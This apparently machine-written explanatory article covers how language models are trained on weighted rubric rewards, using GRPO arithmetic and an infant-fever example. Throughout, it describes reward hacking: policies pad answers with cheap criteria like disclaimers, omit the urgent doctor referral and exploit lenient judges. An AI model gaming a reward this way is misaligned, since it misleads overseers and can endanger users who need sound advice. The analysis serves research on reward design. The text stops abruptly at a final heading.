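# Weighted rubrics as training rewards, and how models game them

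## What a rubric reward is and how a model is trained on it

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, each worth a stated number of points. In 2025, several research groups began to train language models with rubrics. The model being trained writes an answer, a second model marks it against the rubric, and a formula turns the marks into one number, called the rubric reward. The training procedure then adjusts the first model so that its later answers earn higher rewards.

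Training on a rubric reward is a form of reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, makes many attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers want good answers, such as sound advice to a worried parent, but they can't measure quality directly, so they train on a number that stands in for it, called a proxy reward. A rubric total is one kind of proxy reward, and it can rise without the answers getting better.

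### Why use a rubric at all

In some fields a program can do the marking. It compares the result of a calculation with the known result, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. Training on such scores goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has driven much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning. The checker in mathematics and code is exact, according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), while nearly everywhere else it is a proxy. (Exact is a generous word for code, since a test suite can miss a bug.)

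No program can check a reply to a medical question this way, because two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad reply may differ from a good one by a single missing instruction. The established alternative is to collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models need many comparisons and tend to latch on to superficial features such as length and formatting. Another method, which doesn't require human comparisons, is to ask a capable language model for a mark from 1 to 10. That works to a degree, but a mark of 6 doesn't show what the answer lacked.

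A rubric breaks the hard question of whether an answer is good into smaller ones that a person or a model can answer fairly easily, such as whether it tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that developers can see what earns points and change it. They count Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that steered a model with one fixed list of written principles for every prompt, among the forerunners. Many of the newer rubrics are written for a single prompt, which makes them more precise but means that somebody has to write thousands of them.

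### From exam to training signal

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses rubrics to test models. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A response gains points for including what a good answer should contain and loses them for misinformation or harmful suggestions. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, so a penalty lowers the score without changing the denominator.

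Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, where they test their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user within the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call anyone, so it earned 7 points and lost 10. Its score was −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowered the score by 20 points, because the answer missed the 10 points for including it and lost another 10 for omitting it.

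Implementations differ in how they handle negative scores. The scoring code in Ravichandran and colleagues raises every negative score to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which claims to follow the official protocol, allows negative scores for individual conversations and clips only their average. The difference would matter more in training than in a benchmark, because raising each negative score to 0 gives a dangerous answer the same reward as an empty one.

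HealthBench measures finished models. Training on rubrics requires criteria for far more prompts than physicians have time to cover, and a way to use the scores to update the model. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues automated the writing of criteria in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Small models from the open Qwen2.5 family wrote answers of varying quality to each instruction, and a much larger Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, then listed the ways an answer could fail. Each entry became a yes/no question with an importance weight between 0 and 100.

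The large model also served as the judge, the usual name for the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion (some papers call it the verifier). It scored every answer on every question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a requirement was exact enough for a program to check, such as a minimum number of a certain letter, they also included the program's score of 0 or 100 in the average. The two kinds of check sometimes disagree. For the request to translate a greeting into Spanish, a program gave full marks for Spanish to a garbled string of scraps from several languages, and the judge gave it 0.

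The weighted average of all these scores determined which of two sampled answers was better. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Its score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, and from 51.3 to 54.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. The paper's title slightly overstates the results, because on AlpacaEval, another test of general helpfulness, training with an off-the-shelf reward model scored 44.8, against 36.2 for training with checklists.

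Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that an answer is acceptable only if it satisfies every item, but they reward the weighted average of the item scores, so an answer can fail an item and still score higher than other answers. In their first experiments, the policy sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response the user wanted instead of the response itself. They suspected reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without improving the intended quality. To fix this, they added the same requirement to every checklist, with the full weight of 100, that the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and must suit the context.

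Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used the rubric score itself as the reward for new answers the policy wrote during training. They collected about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many scientific ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, and both models were given reference answers. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, some of them too specific to use for other prompts. For example, one medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, and its rubric requires the answer to apply a particular formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents.

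Every criterion also has a label, which the researchers converted into a weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. A pitfall is a common mistake, and the paper says that pitfalls are worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding the mistake earns points. The sample rubrics in the appendix don't entirely match this description. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric states that the answer does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, and its value is −1. If a criterion worded that way were added to the sum at +0.9, it would reward the policy for leaving the risks out. The researchers may have reworded such items before training, but the paper does not say.

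### One training step

Suppose a parent writes that a ten-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. At that age a fever can be the only sign of a serious infection, so a good answer must above all tell the parent to take the baby to a doctor now. The rubric for this prompt might look as follows.

| | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Says the baby needs urgent medical assessment | 10 |
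| B | Explains why fever at this age is serious | 5 |
| C | Mentions fluids | 4 |
| D | Lists warning signs | 4 |
| E | Contains the phrase "this is not medical advice" | 2 |
| F | Recommends aspirin | −8 |

A training step begins with the prompt. The policy writes several different answers to it; in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues it wrote 16. The judge goes through each answer criterion by criterion and returns a verdict, 1 for met and 0 for not met. Then comes the arithmetic. If $c_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, the reward is

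$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This is the weighted sum, which some papers call explicit aggregation. Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The checker for a mathematics problem uses the same formula with one criterion, "the final answer is correct", and a weight of 1.

When a rubric has negative weights, its developers must decide whether to count them in the denominator. If they are counted, the denominator in the fever case is 17, and an answer with all the good features and no aspirin would score 25/17, or 1.47. HealthBench counts only positive points, which gives a denominator of 25 and a maximum score of 1, and the figures below follow that rule. Developers can also avoid the question by not using negative weights. Gunjal and colleagues did so by wording their criteria positively. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped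 penalties in *RubricHub* after a trial on HealthBench in which a policy trained with them scored 63.2 and a policy trained without them scored 66.2. They attribute the difference to the judge, which marks negative criteria less accurately.

Suppose the policy writes two answers to the parent. The short one says that the baby needs to see a doctor urgently and explains why. It meets A and B and scores 15/25 = 0.60. The long one explains why fever is serious in small babies, recommends frequent feeds, lists the warning signs to watch for and adds the disclaimer, but never says that the baby needs to see a doctor. It meets B, C, D and E and also scores 15/25 = 0.60. Any paediatrician would prefer the short answer, but both earn the same reward in training.

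What the policy learns from a score depends on the other scores around it. Gunjal and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a prompt. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

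$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*OR Else* (2026), a later paper on policy optimization, explains that an answer's advantage is positive if it scored above the group's mean and negative if it scored below. If every answer in the group scores the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

Suppose the policy writes a group of four answers: the short one, the long one, a full one that meets A, B, C and D, and a bad one that mentions fluids and recommends aspirin. The mean reward is 0.49 and the standard deviation is about 0.40.

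| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A, B, C, D | 0.92 | +1.08 |
| Short | A, B | 0.60 | +0.28 |
| Long | B, C, D, E | 0.60 | +0.28 |
| Bad | C, F | −0.16 | −1.64 |

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In this form of GRPO, every token of an answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives the same advantage, so the update does not separate the sentences that earned points from the rest. The disclaimer in the long answer is reinforced as much as the explanation next to it, and an answer that leaves a feverish ten-week-old at home becomes slightly more likely. To keep each update small, GRPO clips the change in each token's probability and, in its original version, adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.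 *RubricHub* omits this penalty. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues ran 300 such steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

### What rubric training achieved

The policy in *Rubrics as Rewards* was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of using the judge. In direct scoring, the judge saw only the prompt and the answer and gave a mark from 1 to 10. In the weighted-sum version, it checked each criterion and the formula combined the results. In holistic scoring, which the paper calls implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric with its labels and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, without the formula.

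Holistic scoring did best, with relative gains over direct scoring of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 points to 26 would count as 30%. The weighted sum also beat the untrained base model and its standard instruction-tuned version, but the researchers describe fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune. People often cite this paper as evidence for the weighted sum, but the 31% and 7% gains came from holistic scoring, which doesn't use one. Why the holistic judge did better is an open question. It may have marked down answers that met the minor criteria but missed the major one, though no experiment in the paper isolates that effect.

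The 31% gain needs more careful interpretation than the 7% gain because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both graded the test and provided the training rewards. A policy that had only learned which wording GPT-4o-mini gives credit for would score higher on HealthBench whether or not its advice had improved. However, physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria and GPT-4o wrote the training criteria, so the policy had not trained on the criteria used in the test. GPQA-Diamond, on which Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten runs, has one correct option per question and no rubric. The 7% gain there is better evidence of whether the policy improved at anything besides satisfying rubrics.

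A second complication is that the rubrics contained extra information. A model stronger than the policy wrote them using a reference answer, while the judge in direct scoring saw neither the rubric nor the reference answer. A fairer baseline is a judge that compares each answer with the reference answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. Over that baseline, holistic scoring with rubrics had only what the paper calls "small but consistent gains". An experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts helps separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the reference answer. Models trained with direct scoring reached 23.9% on held-out conversations, and those trained with scoring against a reference answer reached 31.7%. Holistic scoring with rubrics led to 35.9% when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. Rubrics therefore helped even without the reference answer, though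 they presumably still contained some of the rubric writer's own knowledge. Physician-written rubrics led to 34.8%, no better than the synthetic ones.

Prompt-specific rubrics also did better than a version that used the same four general criteria (correct, complete, concise, helpful) for every prompt. Rubrics seem to help weak judges most. When a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters supplied the rewards, Gunjal and colleagues report 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, compared with 27.9% and 25.3% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

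Later work pushed the scores much higher. Li and colleagues built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, averaging more than 30 criteria for medical and writing prompts, and trained on the weighted sum. Their medical model, trained from a base model with 14 billion parameters, rose from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench. GPT-5, a far more capable system by most measures, scored 67.2. The medical model also scored 83.2 to GPT-5's 80.0 on LLMEval-Med, a second medical benchmark, so the result is not an accident of one test. But a science model trained with the same recipe answered only 58.5% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, against 85.7% for GPT-5. It seems unlikely that a model of this size knows more medicine than GPT-5. More likely, training against thousands of detailed rubrics written by language models taught it thoroughly what an answer to a health question should contain, which is useful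 but is also what rubric benchmarks measure.

### Where score and quality can part

The fever rubric already has most of the weak points. Somebody chose its weights, and a different choice could have changed which answer won. If the disclaimer had been worth 6 points instead of 2, the long answer would have beaten the short one by 19 to 15. Weights also don't reliably affect training the way their values suggest. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

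Because the points are added together, a response can make up for missing one item by satisfying others. Fluids, warning signs and the disclaimer are together worth 10 points, the same as sending the baby to a doctor, so a response can leave out the doctor and recover the lost points with those three. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces lists of 20 to 30 items with two to five broader ones to make such substitutions harder.

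Criterion E only checks whether the answer contains a phrase, so a program will pass any answer that includes it, even one that goes on to give confident and mistaken medical advice. Criterion A needs a judge, and a lenient judge may accept "you could mention it to your doctor" as urgent assessment. Li and colleagues compared judges with human markers on 940 criteria using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and equals 1 when two markers always agree. A judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.58, and judges with 30 billion or more reached between 0.74 and 0.80. This agreement is respectable, but the judges still give many wrong verdicts that the policy can exploit.

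A rubric doesn't penalize faults that nobody thought to list. The fever rubric doesn't mention paracetamol, so an answer could meet A, B, C and D, recommend a dangerous dose of it, and still score 0.92.

These errors are small in any single answer, but training repeats them over hundreds of steps and many thousands of sampled answers, and it reinforces whichever way of earning points appears most often. These are the conditions in which Goodhart's law applies, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.

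## What a criterion's weight does during training

A criterion's written weight is only one of several things that determine how hard training pushes the policy towards meeting it. In the fever rubric, urgent medical assessment is worth ten points and the disclaimer two, but training rarely pushes the policy five times as hard towards the first as towards the second.

### The price of a criterion

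Under the weighted sum, meeting criterion $i$ adds $w_i/W$ to the reward, where $W$ is the total weight. With 25 points available, meeting the urgent assessment criterion (A) adds 0.40, and meeting the disclaimer criterion (E) adds 0.08.

A criterion's weight doesn't reflect how hard the criterion is to meet. The disclaimer is a fixed string that a policy can attach to any answer. Explaining why fever is serious at ten weeks (B, five points) takes some knowledge of infections in young babies, and a policy without that knowledge won't earn the points however many answers it writes. The disclaimer is worth only two points, but those may be the easiest points in the rubric to earn.

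### Only differences within a group count

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a criterion affects the update only if some answers meet it and others don't. Suppose the policy has not yet learned to send the baby to a doctor, and writes these four answers:

| Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | 0.60 | +1.57 |
| B, C | 0.36 | +0.12 |
| C, E | 0.24 | −0.60 |
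| C | 0.16 | −1.08 |

The mean reward is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.166. Criterion A accounts for 40% of the points but has no effect on the update, because all four answers miss it. Criterion C has no effect either, because all four answers mention fluids. The update most strongly reinforces the answer with the most padding, whose advice would leave a feverish baby at home.

*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives a formula that makes this explicit. If $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ for answer $i$, and $p_j$ is the share of answers in the group that meet the criterion, then (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero)

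$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij} - p_j)}{W\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the answers agree on a criterion, $c_{ij}$ equals $p_j$ and the term is zero. For the top answer in the table, B contributes 0.60 to the advantage, D contributes 0.72 and E contributes 0.24. The four-point criterion D contributes more than the five-point criterion B because only one answer lists the warning signs, while two explain why the fever is serious.

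Criteria can drop out in this way because they are too easy or too hard. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that many important criteria are either already met by every answer or out of the policy's reach. The first cause seems to dominate when whole groups end up with identical scores. In the experiments of *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), groups had identical scores because every answer met every criterion, and almost never because the rubric rejected every answer.

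Between these extremes, the pull of a criterion depends on how often the policy meets it. If criteria are independent, the covariance between meeting criterion $j$ and the advantage is proportional to $w_j\,p_j(1-p_j)$, which is largest when half the answers meet the criterion. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers recommend urgent assessment and 50% contain the disclaimer. The product is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.20 for the assessment and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 for the disclaimer, so the two-point criterion pulls two and a half times as hard as the ten-point one. With sixteen answers to a group, about 72% of groups will contain no answer that recommends assessment. In the remaining groups, an answer that recommends it may well receive a large advantage.

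Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the weights further. In a group where every answer meets A, B, C and D, and half also include the disclaimer, the rewards are 1.00 and 0.92, and the advantages are +1 and −1. In a group where the answers differ only in whether they send the baby to a doctor, the advantages are again +1 and −1, so a ten-point difference produces updates of the same strength as a two-point difference.

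*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with two rewards of one point each. A pair of answers that score 0 and 1 receives the same advantages as a pair that score 0 and 2. Some later versions of GRPO avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task in which a small model had to call external tools and lay out its output in a set format. The model made correct calls about as often as under ordinary GRPO, but 0% of its outputs were in the right format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Format was worth at most 1 point, while the score for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, so the policy may have learned the format under ordinary GRPO only because standardisation amplified small differences.

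### Nominal and effective weights

Examiners ran into this problem long before anyone trained a language model. Suppose an exam consists of two papers worth 100 marks each. If every candidate scores between 60 and 65 on the first and between 20 and 90 on the second, the second paper decides the ranking almost alone. Test theory therefore distinguishes a component's nominal weight, which is its share of the marks, from its effective weight, which is its share of the variance in the total. If $T$ is the total number of points, the effective weight of component $j$ is

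$$e_j = \frac{w_j\,\mathrm{cov}(c_j, T)}{\mathrm{var}(T)}$$

and the effective weights of all the components add up to 1. For the four answers above, they come out as follows.

| | Criterion | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgent assessment | 40% | 0% |
| B | Why the fever is serious | 20% | 51% |
| C | Fluids | 16% | 0% |
| D | Warning signs | 16% | 38% |
| E | Disclaimer | 8% | 12% |

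(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) A GRPO advantage is a standardised total, so the last column describes the training signal, while the middle column describes what the rubric's author intended. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn written music into programs, also warns that when GRPO standardises only after adding up the rewards, the components that vary most can dominate, even if the others carry substantial weights. An exam board can calculate effective weights after one sitting and adjust the marks before the next, but in rubric training the effective weights differ from prompt to prompt and change as the policy learns, so a single correction at the start won't stay accurate.

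### Duplicate criteria

Overlapping criteria also change the effective weights. Suppose the fever rubric gains two criteria, "recommends frequent feeds" and "explains how to prevent dehydration", each worth four points like the existing criterion on fluids. One sentence telling the parent to offer frequent feeds so that the baby doesn't become dehydrated could now earn 12 points, two more than sending the baby to a doctor, although nobody decided that fluids matter more. The score's variance grows faster than the points do, because three four-point criteria that are always met or missed together produce three times as much variance as three independent ones.

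*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates this with a question about longer working hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. A less informative answer scores higher because its one recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Repeating a criterion across prompts has a similar effect. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that many criteria in training sets are generic templates, such as "well-organized", that recur across rubrics. A template influences the policy on every prompt whose rubric includes it, whereas the criterion about taking the baby to a doctor does so on only one. A trick that satisfies the template therefore earns reward thousands of times, even if the template's weight in each rubric is small.

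### Two ways to count a penalty

The fever rubric subtracts eight points for recommending aspirin. There are two common ways to turn such a penalty into a reward. The first, often called clipping, deducts the points and raises any negative total to zero. The second gives credit for avoiding the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method. An answer earns the size of the penalty for each unwanted feature it avoids, and the reward is the points earned divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 33 for the fever rubric. An empty answer scores 0 under the first method and 8/33, or about 0.24, under the second, because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

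The second rule gives a blank page about a quarter of the maximum reward, but this makes no difference in GRPO. If an answer has earned $s$ points after deductions, the first rule gives $s/25$ before clipping and the second gives $(s+8)/33$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the added 8, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 25 or the 33. Yang and colleagues prove that any denominator shared by a whole group cancels out of the advantages. The extra credit matters only when someone uses the raw reward, for example to compare training runs or to select prompts whose scores fall below a threshold.

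Clipping, however, changes the advantages because it gives different negative totals the same reward. This matters most when the policy is still writing poor answers.

| Answer | Points | Advantage with credit for avoidance | Advantage with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions fluids | 4 | +1.34 | +1.73 |
| Empty | 0 | +0.45 | −0.58 |
| Mentions fluids, recommends aspirin | −4 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
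| Recommends aspirin | −8 | −1.34 | −0.58 |

With clipping, the last three answers receive the same low reward. Once an answer's total has reached zero, further violations don't lower its reward, so a policy that has already recommended aspirin could add other dangerous advice without further penalty. Clipping has little effect in a group with better answers. In the group from the first section, which contained three reasonable answers and one that recommended aspirin, it changes the bad answer's advantage only from −1.64 to −1.59.

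### How the judge's scores change the weights

The calculations so far assume a judge that returns 1 or 0, but some systems use graded scores. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask the judge whether an answer satisfies a criterion, and compute the score as the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No". A score of +20 means the judge puts almost all the probability on "Yes", and a score near 0 means it gives "Yes" and "No" about equal probability.

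A judge may separate good answers from bad ones sharply on one criterion and only slightly on another. Fan and colleagues measure this with the reward gain $\Delta_k$, the average score of answers that truly satisfy criterion $k$ minus the average score of those that don't. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if an answer truly satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's score is then

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

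where $a_k$ is the average score of answers that fail the criterion and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise that averages zero. In a weighted sum, the criterion enters as $w_k D_k$. Satisfying it therefore raises the expected total by $w_k\Delta_k$, where the rubric's author had in mind $w_k$. Fan and colleagues call the unevenness of these gains reward gain imbalance.

The gain can vary widely between criteria. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average would have a gain of about 31, and one the same distance below it a gain of about 13. If the disclaimer, with a weight of 2, had the higher gain and the explanation of the fever, with a weight of 5, had the lower, their effective coefficients would be almost equal, at 2 × 31 = 62 and 5 × 13 = 65. It seems plausible that the disclaimer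 would have the higher gain, since an exact phrase is easier to recognise than a good explanation. The gain also varies between criteria when the verdicts are 1 and 0. It is then the share of answers satisfying the criterion that the judge passes, minus the share of answers failing the criterion that it passes, and it averaged 0.71 for the same judge.

The natural remedy, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, made the rewards rank answers correctly less often in tests by Fan and colleagues. They used PointRubric, a dataset that includes the true verdict on every criterion, and counted how often the rewards put a whole group of candidate answers in the right order, with answers that satisfied more criteria always ranked above those that satisfied fewer. Equalising the gains lowered the figure from 75.30% to 70.26%. On a second dataset, with a larger Qwen model as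 the judge, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

It fell because rescaling a criterion also rescales its noise. Suppose the judge's scores typically vary by 5 on each criterion. On a criterion with a gain of 30, dividing by the gain shrinks this noise to 0.17, which is small compared with the new gap of 1 between satisfying and failing answers. If the gain is only 5, the rescaled noise is 1, as large as the gap itself. Equalising the gains therefore gives the least reliable criteria more influence. The imbalance also helps when the better answer satisfies the high-gain criteria, because it widens the margin. When the imbalance favoured the better answer, pairs were ranked correctly 99.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

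Fan and colleagues therefore limit the imbalance without removing it. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools the judge's scores for all the answers to a prompt on all the criteria and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster. It then moves every score outside the two clusters' medians to the nearer median and leaves the scores in between unchanged. After this, a single criterion can separate two answers by at most its weight times the distance between the medians. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups on PointRubric to 77.22%, and to 42.12% in the setting with the larger judge. Most of the benefit comes from capping high scores, since a version that did only that ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for the full method.

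The difference was larger in training. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training. Averaged over three runs, it reached 45.8 when trained on raw scores, 48.5 when trained on the judge's probabilities and 52.2 with Dual-Center Clipping. WritingBench uses its own critic model, so the gains didn't come simply from learning to score well with the training judge. But the training comparison covered only one small model and one kind of task, and it left out plain yes/no verdicts, which most rubric training uses.

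### Where the weights come from

Researchers often choose weights casually, even though much happens between a written weight and its effect. Gunjal and colleagues had numerical weights from the model that wrote their rubrics, but they used its labels instead and set a value for each by hand because this was easier to implement and interpret. On their scale, an Important criterion (0.7) and an Optional one (0.3) together count as much as an Essential one (1.0), and two Important criteria count for more.

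Fan and colleagues tested whether such importance weights help to rank answers. PointRubric's official weights are 3 points for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. The test defined the correct order as the one these weights produce from the true verdicts, which should have given them an advantage. Compared with equal weights, they ordered more groups correctly in four of ten settings, fewer in four and the same number in two. A small network that learned weights from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten. Most of the differences are small, under two percentage points for the official weights, but the results give little reason to trust importance ratings as weights when the judge is noisy.

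By 2024, researchers at OpenAI had already used weights fitted to data to teach a model when and how to refuse harmful requests (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). A judge estimated the probability that statements such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language" were true of an answer. The researchers multiplied these probabilities by weights and added the result to an ordinary reward model's score. To find the weights, they had a model write sets of answers whose correct ranking they already knew. For a request that the model should refuse, a set might contain an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer that supplied the harmful content. They then fitted the weights so that the rewards gave the same ranking.

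The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests, while a model trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7. But a model trained only to be helpful had already scored 95.8, and the comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed. Fitted weights also depend on the answers used to fit them, so they may no longer rank answers correctly after training has changed what the policy writes.

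More recent methods adjust the weights during training. POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, keeps the human weights for evaluation but multiplies them during training by factors that favour criteria on which the policy's current answers differ. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes each factor as depending on the spread of verdicts within the group, changing gradually from step to step and staying within fixed limits. The reward also averages over categories of criteria, so that a category with many criteria doesn't dominate the reward. Keeping the human weights in the formula matters. A related method, DIVA, weights criteria almost entirely by the variance of their verdicts. In the fever group above, it would give the disclaimer the same weight as the explanation of why the fever is serious, because two of the four answers meet each criterion.

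Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R with three base models on two datasets. It beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The main measures were the average rubric reward and the share of answers that met every required criterion. These results are good evidence that models trained with POW3R learn to satisfy rubrics faster, but weaker evidence that their answers improve. When Yang and colleagues tried reweighting of this kind, it scored below ordinary GRPO.

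Reweighting cannot help with a criterion that every answer in the group fails. *RuACT* (2026) includes a simplified version of POW3R that multiplies a criterion's weight by up to 1.5 when the answers are evenly split on it and leaves the weight unchanged when they all pass or all fail. Applied to the four answers that miss urgent assessment, it changes their advantages from +1.57, +0.12, −0.60 and −1.08 to +1.55, +0.14, −0.60 and −1.10, so the padded answer still has the highest advantage. *CompoWorld* gives more weight to criteria that few answers meet, which would raise the weight of urgent assessment here, but that weight would still multiply a difference of zero between the answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) pools criteria of similar severity across prompts and shifts weight towards the pools that the policy keeps failing. This would at least ensure that urgent assessment carried a high weight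 once an answer recommended it.

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, standardises each reward separately within the group before weighting and adding them, then standardises the total across the whole batch of prompts. A group that splits evenly on the disclaimer alone would then produce a fifth of the push of a group that splits evenly on urgent assessment alone, in line with the written weights. On the AIME mathematics competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.4% of problems after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. It had solved 29.8% before training, but it was then free to write at length, whereas the training also rewarded short answers. With a model of 7 billion parameters, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five mathematics tests, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO consistently outperforms it. They also used only two or three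 rewards at a time. In a rubric with thirty criteria, separate standardisation might cause the problem that Fan and colleagues found when they equalised gains. If a judge wrongly credits one answer out of sixteen with a criterion that none of them meets, that answer's standardised score on the criterion is 3.9.

GDPO doesn't stop a policy from optimizing for the easiest points either. In the mathematics experiments, a correct answer earned one point and an answer of no more than 4,000 tokens earned another. Under both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly every length point within about 100 steps, while its accuracy initially fell. When Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of answers over the limit hardly changed. It clearly rose on AIME only when the weight was 0.25.

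Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The effect of changing the weights also became more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of long answers rose steadily.

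## Adding up the points: how easy criteria make up for a missed essential one

A weighted sum adds the points for each criterion separately, so an answer that misses an essential criterion can make up the lost points by meeting easier ones. This is usually called compensation. Liu and colleagues got better results when they gave the point for brevity only to answers that were also correct.

If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward is

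$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{W}$$

where $W$ is the total of the positive weights. Suppose the policy adds the disclaimer (E) to half of its answers to the worried parent. Adding it to all of them raises the expected reward by 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. To gain as much from urgent assessment (A), the policy would have to recommend it in 12% of its answers instead of 2%, which is harder to learn.

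The highest-scoring answer still meets every criterion, so the sum doesn't favour leaving out the doctor. But a policy can collect a lot of reward before it learns to meet the hard criteria, and what it adds along the way may make its answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that this is an argument about the objective and doesn't prove what training will do. It tests the argument in the most detailed experiment so far on how the method of adding up points affects a policy.

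### Higher coverage, worse answers

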